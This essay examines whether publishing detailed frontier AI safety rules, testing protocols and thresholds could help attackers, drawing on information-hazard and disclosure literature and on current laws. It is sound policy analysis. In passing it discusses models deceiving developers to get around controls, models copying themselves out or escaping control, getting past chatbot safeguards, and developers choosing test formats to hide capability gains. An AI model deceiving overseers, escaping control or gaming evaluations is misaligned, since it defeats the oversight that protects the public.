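# Does publishing detailed AI safety requirements reveal how to build dangerous systems?

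## What does a detailed AI safety requirement contain, and why might publishing it be dangerous?

An AI safety requirement is anything that a law, regulation, official standard or government framework obliges an AI developer to do or to show. Most of the requirements under debate concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early outline of how to regulate these models, started from the worry that they might let a non-expert design a biological or chemical weapon, or might make catastrophic cyberattacks possible. It also raised concerns about proliferation, which means more people, firms or states gaining the ability to build or use a dangerous system.

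A detailed AI safety requirement specifies what to test, what is forbidden and the point at which a system becomes dangerous. If it is published, the people lawmakers hope to stop can read it too, and may learn something from it. But without these details, developers cannot tell what they are required to do, and regulators cannot tell whether they have done it.

The pressure in 2026 has been for more detailed requirements. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. But according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce them, and developers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance and even what "frontier" means. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and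 Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach, the first being the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level. It argues that without common standards, regulators can't set requirements and examiners can't enforce them.

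### The four parts of a rule

A safety rule for frontier models, once someone has filled it in, has a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a demand for evidence.

The threshold is the amount of computing power, or the level of capability, at which a duty begins. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model, and estimated that this much computing would cost close to $100 million or more. Computing thresholds are attractive because a developer can work out before training whether it will cross one, but better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations each year. Capability thresholds avoid that problem but are harder to define precisely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes one from the safety policy of the developer Anthropic (a company document, not a law). A model crosses it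 if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls that wording a poor proxy for the risk and will probably revise it.

The test is usually a capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something dangerous. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability, such as extra training, software tools, or instructions to reason step by step. A model that fails a task under plain questioning may manage it with this help, so a rule that names a test without specifying the elicitation methods leaves the result largely to the tester. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that reporting rules should define both the exact capabilities to report and the evaluations that detect them, and found no regulation or industry standard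 that did both.

A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as a filter on its answers or a restriction on who may use it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed matching safeguards to a model's assessed risk. A model with no severe risks would need no extra safeguards. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses might need identity checks on customers and limits on further training. If the developer could not confidently control a severe risk, it would not release the model and would consider deleting it.

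The developer must hand over evidence that it did all this. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes that reporting requirements should probably be quite specific. The documents that developers produce to satisfy a rule can be dangerous even when the text of the rule, such as "submit your test records", is harmless. Full transcripts of internal tests help outside evaluators catch bad methods and misleading results, but they might also expose information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out.

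### One rule at three levels of detail

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. In its most general form the rule might read:

> The developer of a frontier model must take reasonable steps to prevent the model from contributing to mass harm.

A hostile reader learns from this that the government is worried. The developer learns little more, and an inspector has nothing specific to ask for.

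The next version names a test area:

> Before releasing a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the developer must test whether the model gives people without specialist training significant help in making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer must add safeguards. The developer must report the result to the regulator in either case.

The reader now knows which field officials fear, what kind of person they have in mind, and how large a model must be to concern them. Anyone who follows the subject would already know this. Anthropic publishes similar wording, and the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government testing body since renamed the AI Security Institute, listed chemical and biological capabilities and offensive hacking as its two areas of work on misuse. The rule still doesn't specify how to run the test or what "significant" means.

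The last version keeps that paragraph and adds a protocol of perhaps forty pages. The protocol lists the tasks that volunteers attempt with and without the model, so that testers can measure uplift, which is how much a tool or piece of information raises someone's chance of success. It explains how experts mark the volunteers' work and how testers should get the best performance from the model. It also sets the score at which safeguards become compulsory and describes the attacks that those safeguards must withstand.

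Different parts of this document would interest different people. The task list contains an expert judgement about how a harmful project divides into stages, and perhaps about which stages are hard. The elicitation pages explain how to get more out of a model, and their methods may work on other models too. The list of attacks records what has defeated safeguards before. The AI Safety Institute's early work with the security company Trail of Bits included a task list of this kind. Experts broke a cyberattack down into discrete tasks and compared language models' performance on each with that of human specialists. The public summary names a couple of the tasks and reports that models might speed up novices on a limited number of tasks overall. A regulator who made that test compulsory would have to decide how many of the remaining details to publish.

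### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, provides the standard vocabulary for this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads, and four of his forms are relevant to safety rules.

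A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the invented rule, only the protocol could contain such details. An idea hazard doesn't require them. The general idea may be enough for a well-prepared person, and sometimes showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Even at the middle level of detail, a rule would carry this risk if it prohibited a capability that few people had thought a model could have.

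An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility that is already public. Bostrom argues that a would-be attacker must search among many ways of doing harm, so anything that narrows the search helps. The better defenders concentrate on the worst vulnerabilities, he adds, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A well-aimed safety rule is one such conclusion. The reply that the information was already on the internet is therefore a good answer to the claim that a rule has released new data, but not a complete answer to the worry that it shows attackers where to look.

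The last form is the template hazard, where people copy a whole way of working. Bostrom mentions that a competitor might imitate the processes and organisational structures that give a firm an advantage. A testing protocol that sets out the staff, equipment and order of work could serve as a plan for a team with other aims.

Finding a hazard in a rule does not show that the hazard matters. Bostrom catalogued the forms of harm without estimating how common or serious they are, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. Anderljung and colleagues worried about stolen and openly released models, and about leaks of what developers tell the regulator, but they did not argue that the wording of a rule could spread know-how. The case against detailed rules has to rely mostly on material from a related debate about whether researchers should publish their tests.

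### What a reader might gain

In that debate it is easy to run together three benefits that a reader could take from a published test or rule.

One danger is that publishing a requirement could help someone build a dangerous system, by training a new model or retraining an existing one to give it a new ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that the question sets used to test for dangerous capabilities are dual-use, because other people could train their own models on them.

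A detailed requirement could also help someone misuse a system that already exists. The sensitive details in this case are methods for eliciting a model's capabilities and known ways around its safeguards. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes "capability keys" that draw unexpected abilities out of a model without much more computing power. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

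The remaining benefit is knowing where the regulator draws the line. A developer that knows the compute threshold can stop training just below it, and one that has the test questions can train its model on the answers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which presents an industry consortium's safety test, warns that once the questions are public, models could repeat the correct answers and score highly while keeping critical safety weaknesses. The AI Safety Institute similarly says it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, which on its face is a concern about cheating, not weapons. Publishing a pass mark doesn't teach anyone how to make anything, but it may still let a dangerous model through if the developer aims for the mark instead of safety.

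How useful these details are depends on who reads them. Rival laboratories have the staff and chips to act on a technical hint immediately. They may also react to test results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that a developer that sees itself falling behind could sacrifice safety to catch up.

A state with money and scientists can still lack a single fact it needs. In 1940, physicists outside Germany withheld a measurement showing that one material was well suited to nuclear reactors. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and spent the war on a substitute they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher (2025) recount this episode in *Governing AI R&D* and add that the basic science behind the bomb was already public by then.

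Small groups are in nearly the opposite position. Anderljung and colleagues observed that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to use, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build one. A group without a data centre has little use for a training method but might benefit greatly from a trick for getting past a safeguard. Small groups also tend to lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice rather than from written instructions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) outlined how the skill needed to reproduce a capability depends on how openly its inventors describe it, but did not specify how much skill and computing power each kind of disclosure saves.

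Regulated firms are the only readers who have to study the rule. They generally know more about their own models than the regulator does, and would mainly learn from the text where the boundary lies between compliance and violation.

### Specificity and publicity

Specificity and publicity, treated as one thing so far, are separate properties of a requirement. Specificity is how exactly the requirement states what a developer must do, measure or avoid, and publicity is how many people may read it.

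A safety requirement can be both exact and fully public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Nobody could train a model from these numbers, and states that distrust one another could hardly verify compliance without them. The AI Safety Institute's test methods are presumably exact too, but few people are allowed to see them.

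| | Anyone may read it | Only a limited group may read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | The limits on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The AI Safety Institute's confidential test methods |
| **General** | The duty to conduct thorough risk assessments that Anderljung and colleagues propose | An unpublished letter in which a ministry asks a developer to "act responsibly" (invented) |

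The bottom right-hand cell has few advantages, since the letter contains nothing worth hiding and outsiders cannot hold anyone to it. The top right-hand cell is the contested one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials were withholding information about it. Secrecy can also backfire, as Bostrom noted, because an enemy who notices someone hiding an idea has reason to think it is worth pursuing.

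Publicity also comes in degrees, which a two-column table can't show. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four options for the findings of outside assessors who work inside a developer: publishing nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of openness for research material. At one level, researchers share prompts or test records only with vetted people who want to repeat the work. At another, they announce that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen. The paper's model is the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not the recipe for making the drug.

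## How could the text of a rule help someone build or misuse a dangerous system?

The claim that a published rule makes the world more dangerous rests on four premises:

1. The text contains something that is not already public.
2. Some reader who might cause harm lacks this information, and the lack is holding that reader back.
3. The reader has the skill, money and equipment to act on it.
4. The added harm is greater than the safety gained by publishing.

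All four conditions must hold for the same piece of text. A rule does not meet them if one detail is new and a different detail is useful to criminals.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined similar conditions for research papers. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model whose larger versions OpenAI at first withheld for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The first factor in their framework is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from each other, which they call counterfactual possession. The second is attackers' capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether they would read and understand the publication and whether they have everything else the project needs.

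Together, these factors mean that publication most helps people who could use a piece of knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves, a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls in that zone depends on the kind of knowledge. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had is valuable even to strong teams. Code matters more to weaker teams, since strong ones could reconstruct it from the paper. A finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, matter most to groups that can't pay for the training.

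Rules rarely contain code and almost never model weights. Most of what they could reveal is closer to insight, such as what is possible or where the danger lies, which well-equipped laboratories and states are best placed to exploit. Testing protocols are the main exception.

AI may enable more readers to act on a technical hint in a rule than could have a few years ago. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites findings that general-purpose models can supply laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting. But practical barriers to making a weapon remain, including the need for tacit knowledge, and the paper treats the increase in real-world risk as very uncertain.

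People who want to publish something often argue that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and ask what policy they would want their whole field to follow. That approach suits a community that could adopt a common norm. A regulator that can't control what companies announce has better reason to take into account what they are about to reveal.

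### Proof that something is possible

A rule can create what Bostrom called an idea hazard. For example, it might ban models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help before anyone has publicly shown a model doing so. A rival laboratory might infer that officials have seen it happen. Research may fail, so a team that knows someone else has succeeded can commit more money to trying.

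The release of "reasoning" models shows how much a company can reveal without publishing its method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced o1, a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement left out the training algorithm, and OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But the company disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, had worked on chains of reasoning, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time spent reasoning. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

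Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, judged competitive with OpenAI's models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek published far more, including the weights of its models. Its revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that an early version called R1-Zero earned rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format, with no constraint on its reasoning. The paper also gives the number of attempts the model made at each question (16), the learning rate and the length of training (10,400 steps). R1-Zero's score on the same olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

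The fact that o1 came out before R1 doesn't establish that DeepSeek learned how to build R1 from it. DeepSeek used a reinforcement learning algorithm that Shao and colleagues had published in 2024, and researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022. Some people suspected that R1 had learned by copying o1's output, but DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that it had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, other laboratories' attempts at replication suggest that the published method works without such copying. This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's success persuaded DeepSeek to invest more in the approach.

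The episode is mostly reassuring for rule-writers, because products reveal much more than rules do. If a rule in September 2024 had required developers to report any use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, it would have revealed about as much as one sentence of OpenAI's announcement, without the evidence that the method worked. Once a capability is on sale, anyone can try it, so a rule that mentions it adds no further proof that it works.

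Officials may learn of a capability from confidential tests of an unreleased model and then write it into a public requirement. That requirement could be the only public sign that the capability exists. It would be a weak sign, because governments also prohibit things they only fear, and a reader can't easily tell whether officials have evidence of the capability.

### A pointer to the promising direction

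A rule can suggest that something is possible without explaining how to do it. For example, if a rule demands extra tests from any developer that combines two particular training methods, a laboratory that had dismissed the combination may reconsider it.

Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that when government AI safety institutes exchange evaluation results, leaks could guide competitors or malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) add in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a numerical test for a dangerous capability gives anyone trying to build that capability a way to measure progress.

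A rule reveals more when it singles out fewer of the plausible techniques. If there are forty, a rule that names one cuts a reader's search to a fortieth, while a rule that names twenty only halves it. Regulators could therefore make a sensitive technique less conspicuous by regulating a broad category, but developers would then have to test more things that don't matter.

Bucknall and colleagues also raise the main objection, arguing that shared protocols on established topics codify techniques people already know, so drafting them is standardisation rather than research. Frontier laboratories presumably follow one another's work more closely than they follow legislation, and they are unlikely to learn a new technique from a published regulation.

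Small groups may be less well informed, but they too could learn only a limited amount from a general description. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, under which developers would publish a description of the attacker they have in mind. The sample text describes a few novices with about $15,000, and assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such people. A hostile reader could treat this as advice on what to learn first. But McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and changed or removed the criteria that reviewers flagged as potentially sensitive. They kept the criterion that calls for a description of the attacker, which is some evidence that specialists don't regard descriptions at this level of detail as dangerous.

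### The scale at which danger begins

A reader might infer from a computing threshold how large a model has to be before it can do something dangerous. A state planning an AI programme could use that number to set a budget, or to decide that it could afford a goal it had thought too expensive.

Numerical thresholds are probably the weakest way for a rule's text to help someone build a dangerous system. Officials choose them partly for convenience, for example to cover only a few large firms. A threshold of 10^26 operations is therefore a poor estimate of where danger starts, and a developer would also need to know which data and algorithms to use. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts of accuracy against computing power, and a trend like that is more useful for planning a system than a single number in a statute.

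A threshold reveals more when it differs from the general one. If a rule set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on one type of scientific data, readers could infer that officials think small, cheap models of this type are dangerous. The inference might be wrong, since the officials may just have been cautious, but it would narrow the search for a dangerous system in a way that a general threshold does not.

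### Methods that a reader could use as a recipe

Elicitation methods present a more serious problem. Thurnherr warns that sharing them could aid the misuse of existing or future models.

Thurnherr examines what the British and American institutes should share with their counterparts in other countries. The criteria for each kind of information are whether it includes companies' proprietary secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. Thurnherr considers evaluation standards, such as which models to test and how, safe to share by default. Detailed evaluation methods, which may include the tasks and the elicitation techniques, fall into a "gray area" and need to be decided case by case. A single regulation could easily contain both kinds of information, the duty to perform a test and the protocol for performing it.

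The paper is about exchanges between governments, but if an institute should hesitate before giving a method to its counterparts abroad, a regulator has even more reason to hesitate before posting it online. However, Thurnherr's categories are broad, and the ratings are judgements, not measurements of what leaked methods have done. The paper calls the framework provisional and recommends using narrower categories.

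Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example of a testing technique that came into general use. Telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. The example also shows how quickly such a technique loses its value as a secret, since nobody gains much by reading about it in a regulation once developers have built it into their products.

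Newer techniques may still be secret. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three unusually detailed safety reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None fully described the elicitation procedures or included an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks. A regulation that spelled out these details could therefore add to what is public, which satisfies the first premise. But the missing details aren't necessarily dangerous, since developers also leave things out to save time or protect trade secrets.

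A published test protocol doesn't have to contain instructions for a weapon, because testers often avoid the dangerous task itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers worried about legal limits and information hazards often use "benign proxy tasks", such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, to estimate how much a model would help with something worse.

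The other reply is that some of the most powerful elicitation methods require retraining the model or switching off its safeguards, and a developer can let official testers do this without letting ordinary customers do it. This restriction works only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are available for download, and a method developed on a closed model may also work on an open one. The details that most deserve protection are therefore elicitation techniques that are new, work on many models and need no special access.

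### The position of the line

Attackers, like developers, can use the text of a rule to stay just within its limits. If a rule required developers to review any customer who asks more than fifty questions about toxins in a day, an attacker who read it could ask forty-nine or open a second account.

Developers may be tempted to shop around for a favourable test. To earn full credit under the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer must publish the scores that would indicate whether a dangerous capability is present or absent. In one sample text, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability. A developer whose model scored 62% would have a reason to look for a version of the test on which the model scored 58%.

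Small choices in a test's format can change its result. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a single-answer multiple-choice virology test and found no improvement over o1, with both models scoring 59%. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, ran it in a harder format that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had no obvious reason to suspect its format, since SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after the report came out. But a less scrupulous developer could choose a format because it hides an improvement.

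Keeping the pass mark from the public would not solve this second problem, because the developer is the one gaming the test and has to know the mark to comply. A better remedy is to withhold the test questions or have someone else run the test. Confidentiality makes more sense for the limit on customers' questions, because the regulated firm needs to know the limit but the person trying to get around it is an outsider.

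### When does publication help defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe give defenders as much attention as attackers. They ask whether defenders would have found the knowledge anyway, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread.

A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the patch to users automatically. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising one another by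 voice.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to safety rules, because they considered deliberate misuse, while much of the purpose of safety rules is to prevent accidents. They also excluded wider benefits such as public accountability. The main defenders differ too. If a rule describes a way around a chatbot's filter, the developer can fix the filter centrally, as with ordinary software. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

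The legal scholar Peter Swire, in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), offered an explanation for why professions disagree about secrecy. Computer security experts tend to say "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases. The illustrative AI examples in this table do not come from his article.

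| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a description of a risk that everyone already knows | Open source: a common format for reporting accidents |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a flaw in an open-weight model that nobody can fix | Information sharing: a new elicitation method |

The difficult cases are in the bottom right-hand cell, because attackers and defenders both want the information. Swire's answer depends partly on how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Chatbot filters are easy to probe, so hiding their rules may not delay attackers for long. A biological weapons project is slow and expensive, so its members can't run thousands of trials to make up for a missing piece of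 information.

Whether disclosure helps also depends on who the defenders are. Disclosure does more good when there are many of them and no way to reach only the friendly ones. Secrecy works better when the authorities know who the defenders are and can order them to act. A regulator of frontier models is closer to the second situation, because it can identify the few companies concerned, send them a document and require them to follow it. But secrecy would exclude outside researchers and small firms that modify open models, some of whom might have spotted mistakes in the document.

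There is some evidence that the choice between limited and full disclosure matters in practice. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws under limited disclosure. Full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks, increased the share of targets they reached and raised the risk of a first attack. Software is an imperfect guide to AI, but the comparison is useful because defenders received information in both groups, and the groups differed in how widely it was shared.

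### A calculation with invented numbers

The same comparison is the right one for AI rules. A regulator could give the details of a protocol confidentially to the firms that must comply, so publication should be judged by the additional safety it brings over that option. Comparing a published protocol with no protocol would be misleading.

Suppose a protocol contains a new elicitation method. The expected harm from publishing it over ten years is

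**readers who could use it × chance they lack it × uplift × harm if they succeed**

Suppose 200 readers want to use the method and have the means to do so. Each has a 10% chance of not already knowing the method and not otherwise learning it elsewhere. For a reader in that position, the method raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percentage points, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of additional deaths is 200 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200.

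Now suppose that publishing the protocol would prevent accidents that would otherwise kill 300 people. On these figures, publication would save a net 100 lives. Most of the benefit comes from the regulated firms testing better, which they could also do with a confidential copy. Assume that a confidential protocol would prevent 270 of the 300 deaths, and that publication would prevent the other 30 because outside experts would find errors in the public version. Assume also that a confidential copy has a one in ten chance of leaking to everyone who would have read the published version.

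| | Deaths prevented | Expected deaths added | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protocol given only to regulated firms | 270 | 20 | 250 |
| Protocol published | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Publishing the detailed protocol is better than having none, but much worse than sharing it confidentially. Publishing becomes the better option if the method is already easy to find. If there is a 1% chance that a reader lacks the method, publishing adds 20 expected deaths but saves 280 lives on balance, compared with 268 under confidential sharing. The two options break even when that chance is about 1.7%. Above that, the added risk outweighs the benefit of extra scrutiny.

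The multiplication requires the uplift for attackers who lack the method, which is easy to confuse with the uplift for attackers in general. If those who lack it are also the least capable, as the Goldilocks zone suggests many of them will be, their uplift may be much smaller. Cutting it to one in ten thousand has the same effect as cutting the chance that they lack the method to 1%, and publishing is again the better choice.

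Real estimates would be much rougher than these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who run realistic uplift studies on weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or international treaties, and that much of the relevant data is classified. It is no easier to find out how many attackers already have a method. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security writer Adam Shostack pointed out that outsiders can't readily tell how well the underground market in information works. He also thought Swire had understated how hard it is to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and Swire replied that it is often hard. Shostack was particularly concerned about defenders who guess too low and assume that attackers will need weeks to work something out.

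## Which parts of AI safety rules reveal something not already known?

Outsiders can check whether anything in the rules would help an attacker, though they can't measure what attackers already know. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act already apply to frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises these rules and quotes much of their wording.

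### Computing thresholds

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have extra duties. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. A company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model it offers in the EU must meet the AI Act's safety requirements, unless the AI Office gives it a waiver.

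California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and the EU sets its at 10^25, so at most one of them could mark the scale at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they chose cautious limits for their draft treaty. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years.

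A state planning an AI programme would learn more from models it can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anyone can run these models and see what a model trained with that much computing can do.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since rescinded, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold hinted that such models could be dangerous at smaller sizes, but the hint was weak because people who build them already know roughly how large they are. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has a separate threshold for such models.

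### What the laws require developers to do

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. One required topic is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A thief who reads this requirement learns that the weights are worth stealing, which was already known, but not how any company protects them.

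If SB 53 led developers to publish anything not already known, it would be in their safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework and can redact sensitive passages before publishing it. The commitments in a framework are also binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so developers have some reason to keep them general. In effect, the legislature has largely left it to companies to decide how much technical detail to publish.

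The law's list of risks also gives an attacker little help. Large developers must assess whether their models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or escape the control of developers and users. They must also consider whether an AI system could commit murder, assault, extortion or theft by itself. The EU Code covers the same weapons, hacking and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation. Such a list could be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but it covers so many kinds of harm that it barely narrows an attacker's search.

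SB 53 also requires developers to report "any critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. This wording shows that officials think models might do this, but developers have published examples of it themselves.

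According to Kodama and Chen, New York's RAISE Act is quite similar to California's law, but it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. The extra detail will therefore appear mostly in what companies write, as in California.

The EU Code comes closest to a technical document. Each company that signs it must set a security goal naming the kinds of attacker it will keep away from its models, and must then adopt "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal". The goal must cover at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, and the Code counts a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. Because this minimum does not name hostile states, an intelligence service might conclude that a developer could comply without being able to keep the service out. This is the nearest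 thing to a disclosed weakness in any of these laws. It is still a poor guide to a particular company's defences, since the Code also tells developers to consider other attackers they expect. An intelligence service also has better ways to learn about those defences.

The Code is more specific about testing. It says that evaluators should have adequate access to a model, which may include:

- its activations, the internal signals it produces as it works;
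- its logits, the scores it gives to possible next words;
- its written reasoning;
- a version with few or no guardrails, if one exists.

It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release, and it calls for outside evaluators as well as the developer's own, unless the new model is similar to one already judged safe.

A hostile reader could learn from this that a model without guardrails shows more of what it can do, but people who try to get past chatbots' filters already know that. The Code doesn't give evaluators a list of dangerous tasks or a pass mark. It is slightly more detailed than the middle version of the invented rule on biological weapons and much less detailed than the forty-page protocol.

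Some sentences in the Code are harmless to publish but require companies to produce sensitive documents. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, to the AI Office. It must also provide a root cause analysis and describe the chain of events. After a theft, the developer would have to explain how the thieves got in, perhaps before it had fixed every similar weakness. The report goes to officials, not the public, but anyone who obtained a copy would learn far more from it than from the Code.

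The Code evidently takes this problem into account, since it calls for extensive access only where the model can be kept secure. The text itself is less of a concern because it contains little that anyone could misuse.

### Which topics are safest to write about?

The laws in force contain little technical detail, so they can't show what would happen if regulators added more. Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to think about this in their study of which kinds of technical safety work geopolitical rivals, such as the United States and China, could do together. They assess four areas of this work for four risks: that cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do damage. The first three risks also apply to published rules, but the last mostly concerns partners who gain access to each other's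 systems, which readers of a rule do not.

They judge verification and protocols to be the safest areas. Verification only involves confirming a claim someone has already made about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it. A method for proving that a training run used a certain number of operations probably wouldn't help anyone train a better model.

Some ways of checking compliance could reveal new information. Some mathematical methods for checking a system could uncover properties that its own developer didn't know about. Inspectors in a data centre might see what security equipment it has, and designing verification hardware could require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.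 AI rules could likewise specify exactly what an inspector may measure, and publishing those limits would tell outsiders very little.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, and they are the most like regulations of the four areas. They mostly codify known techniques, but the risk could depend on the topic and on how specific the protocol is. Bucknall and colleagues give detailed best practices on national security as an example of what to avoid. Standards for protecting model weights show where the boundary between what to share and what to withhold might lie. Countries could agree on a common framework and on ways to check that a developer meets it, while each developer keeps its actual defences confidential.

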